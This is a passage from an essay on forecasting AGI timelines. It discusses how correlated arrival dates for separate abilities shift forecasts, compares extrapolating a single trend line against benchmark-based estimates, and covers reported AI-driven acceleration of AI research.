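| 1 | 90% |

The same effect can move a date by years. If each of ten abilities has a median arrival date of 2030, with a standard deviation of four years, and they all arrive together, the median date for having all ten is also 2030. If their arrival dates are independent, the chance of having all ten reaches 50% only when each has a 93% chance of having arrived, which happens in 2036. Two forecasters who agree about every ability could therefore disagree by six years about AGI because they make different assumptions about whether the abilities arrive together.

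The calculation needs the correlation between the *arrival dates* of different abilities across possible futures. For example, if vision reaches human level late, we need to know how much later to expect memory to reach it. The median correlation between two benchmarks in Epoch AI's data was 0.73, but that measures how scores vary together across existing models. An ability that every model lacks has no correlation in the benchmark data, yet it could still delay an all-round system for years.

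The dates for different abilities may be fairly closely linked, because a shortage of chips or an international pause would delay almost all of them, and a better training method could speed up many at once. But some abilities may have their own obstacles. Robots, for example, need data about handling objects, which text can't supply.

Even when abilities are highly correlated, the chance of having all of them by some year is no higher than the chance of having the least likely one. If nine abilities each have a 99% chance of arriving by then and the tenth has a 40% chance, the chance of all ten is at most 40%, although the average is 93%. In Metaculus's strong version, the tenth ability could well be assembling the car.

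### Extrapolating a single line

Most forecasters extend one trend rather than estimate ten dates. The trend might be the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single ability score inferred from many benchmarks) or the length of task that models can complete. Most of the difficulty is in then estimating what score or task length would mean that a model "can replace a software team", since neither measure defines that threshold.

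In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained why they had grown dissatisfied with task length. It was unclear what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

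Months to go = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median value in their full model, adds only about four months. The starting point matters more. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift. Starting from that number gives 44 months, or the spring of 2030.

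Kokotajlo was struck that he got basically the same date from task length, uplift and company revenue. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the team admits in the post that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The best argument for a single trend line is that the alternatives are harder to extrapolate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025 that models master each new benchmark too quickly for anyone to draw a long trend through it. METR's task-length measure avoids this problem by putting tasks from several tests on one scale.

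Scores on a single dimension can also jump without warning, while an index that averages many tests is much steadier. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, leading models went from below 1% in the spring of 2026 to almost 100% in the autumn, which no trend line drawn in the spring would have predicted. *A Definition of AGI* gives two scores for long-term memory storage, both zero, so they can't be used to project a trend.

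Extending simple trends has also worked well compared with relying on intuition. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little, superforecasters most of all. Todd's own forecast, which tried to extend existing trends, was also too low, but better than most. Similarly, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey predicted that the longest task models could do with 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

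A single trend line can't show which abilities improved. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the Epoch index goes with a doubling in the length of task a model can complete with 80% success. The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August, so task length should double every four months. That conversion holds for METR's tasks, which mostly involve software and can be checked by a computer. On other work, the same model may be much further ahead or behind.

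Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, on software tasks that are especially cheap and easy to check, models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's figure. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon two or three times shorter than METR's. The horizons for the two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is about two years of progress if horizons double every four months. Forecasts of when AI will do a month of work can therefore differ by about two years depending on the kind of task, even if everyone accepts the same trend.

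Naam thinks the shortfall on real work is far larger. In data from inside the companies, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than the index implies. Some of this gap may come from how people's time was counted. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the area can be up to ten times faster. If that explained a full factor of ten, the remaining gap would be a factor of three or four, close to Redwood's estimate. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing quickly, and Redwood had seen no sign of that. A constant gap moves forecast dates back by a fixed number of months, whereas a growing one means the trend line has the wrong slope for that kind of work.

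Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use the Epoch index as the default scale in their charts but don't defend it strongly. In the August post, they call the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis index shows variation that a single scale hides, since its projected dates for AI to surpass people range from "already crossed" to mid-2028 depending on the axis.

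### Which abilities are enough?

Many purposes don't require a forecast of when an all-round system will arrive. A superhuman AI researcher would have to write software, run experiments and judge which experiments are worth running, a skill that people in the field call research taste. It could change the speed of AI development even if it couldn't recognize a melody, comfort a patient or assemble a model car, and even if it met neither the Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute definition.

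AI already seems to affect that speed. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on November 5 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the figure at 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in charge and used the models mainly as assistants. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

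This report is the main reason that Lifland's group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it has the weakness of any single index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

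The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on research taste. Brendan Halstead wrote in August that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. Those tasks again had checkable answers. METR had found models poor at designing new tests of AI systems, a task without checkable answers. If taste on open-ended problems improves more slowly than coding, companies could have an automated coder for years before they have an automated researcher. Zvi expects very fast progress but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

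Forecasters also disagree about how much such an automated researcher would speed up progress on the other abilities. Lifland's group expects it to build better systems quickly, which is why a top-expert-dominating AI follows so closely in their forecast. In the ten-ability example, automated research would be a common cause that makes the remaining arrival dates move together. Their earlier model allowed for delay. Halstead gave a 25% chance that obstacles would make the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months, and Lifland worried about data shortages. Abilities that take weeks of experience or physical practice to test seem most likely to lag. People who expect large obstacles can accept the 2027 date for AI research and still think all-round AI is decades away.

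A single dangerous ability may be enough to cause serious harm, so the chance that at least one arrives matters. Suppose ten abilities could each cause serious harm, and each has a 10% chance of arriving by some year. The chance that at least one arrives by then is 65% if they are independent (1 − 0.9^10), but only 10% if they all arrive together. Independence therefore makes a surprise from some single ability more likely, even though it makes an all-round system less likely by the same year.

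Codebreaking may be such a case. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, US security agencies and companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography and hacking. He treats this as a sign of what AI can do, though he was still waiting for clearer facts. A week earlier, his *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but that AI was still remarkably bad at writing. An AI that could do the mathematics but not the writing would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test in any occupation that depends on good prose, yet banks that rely on today's encryption would still have to respond to it.
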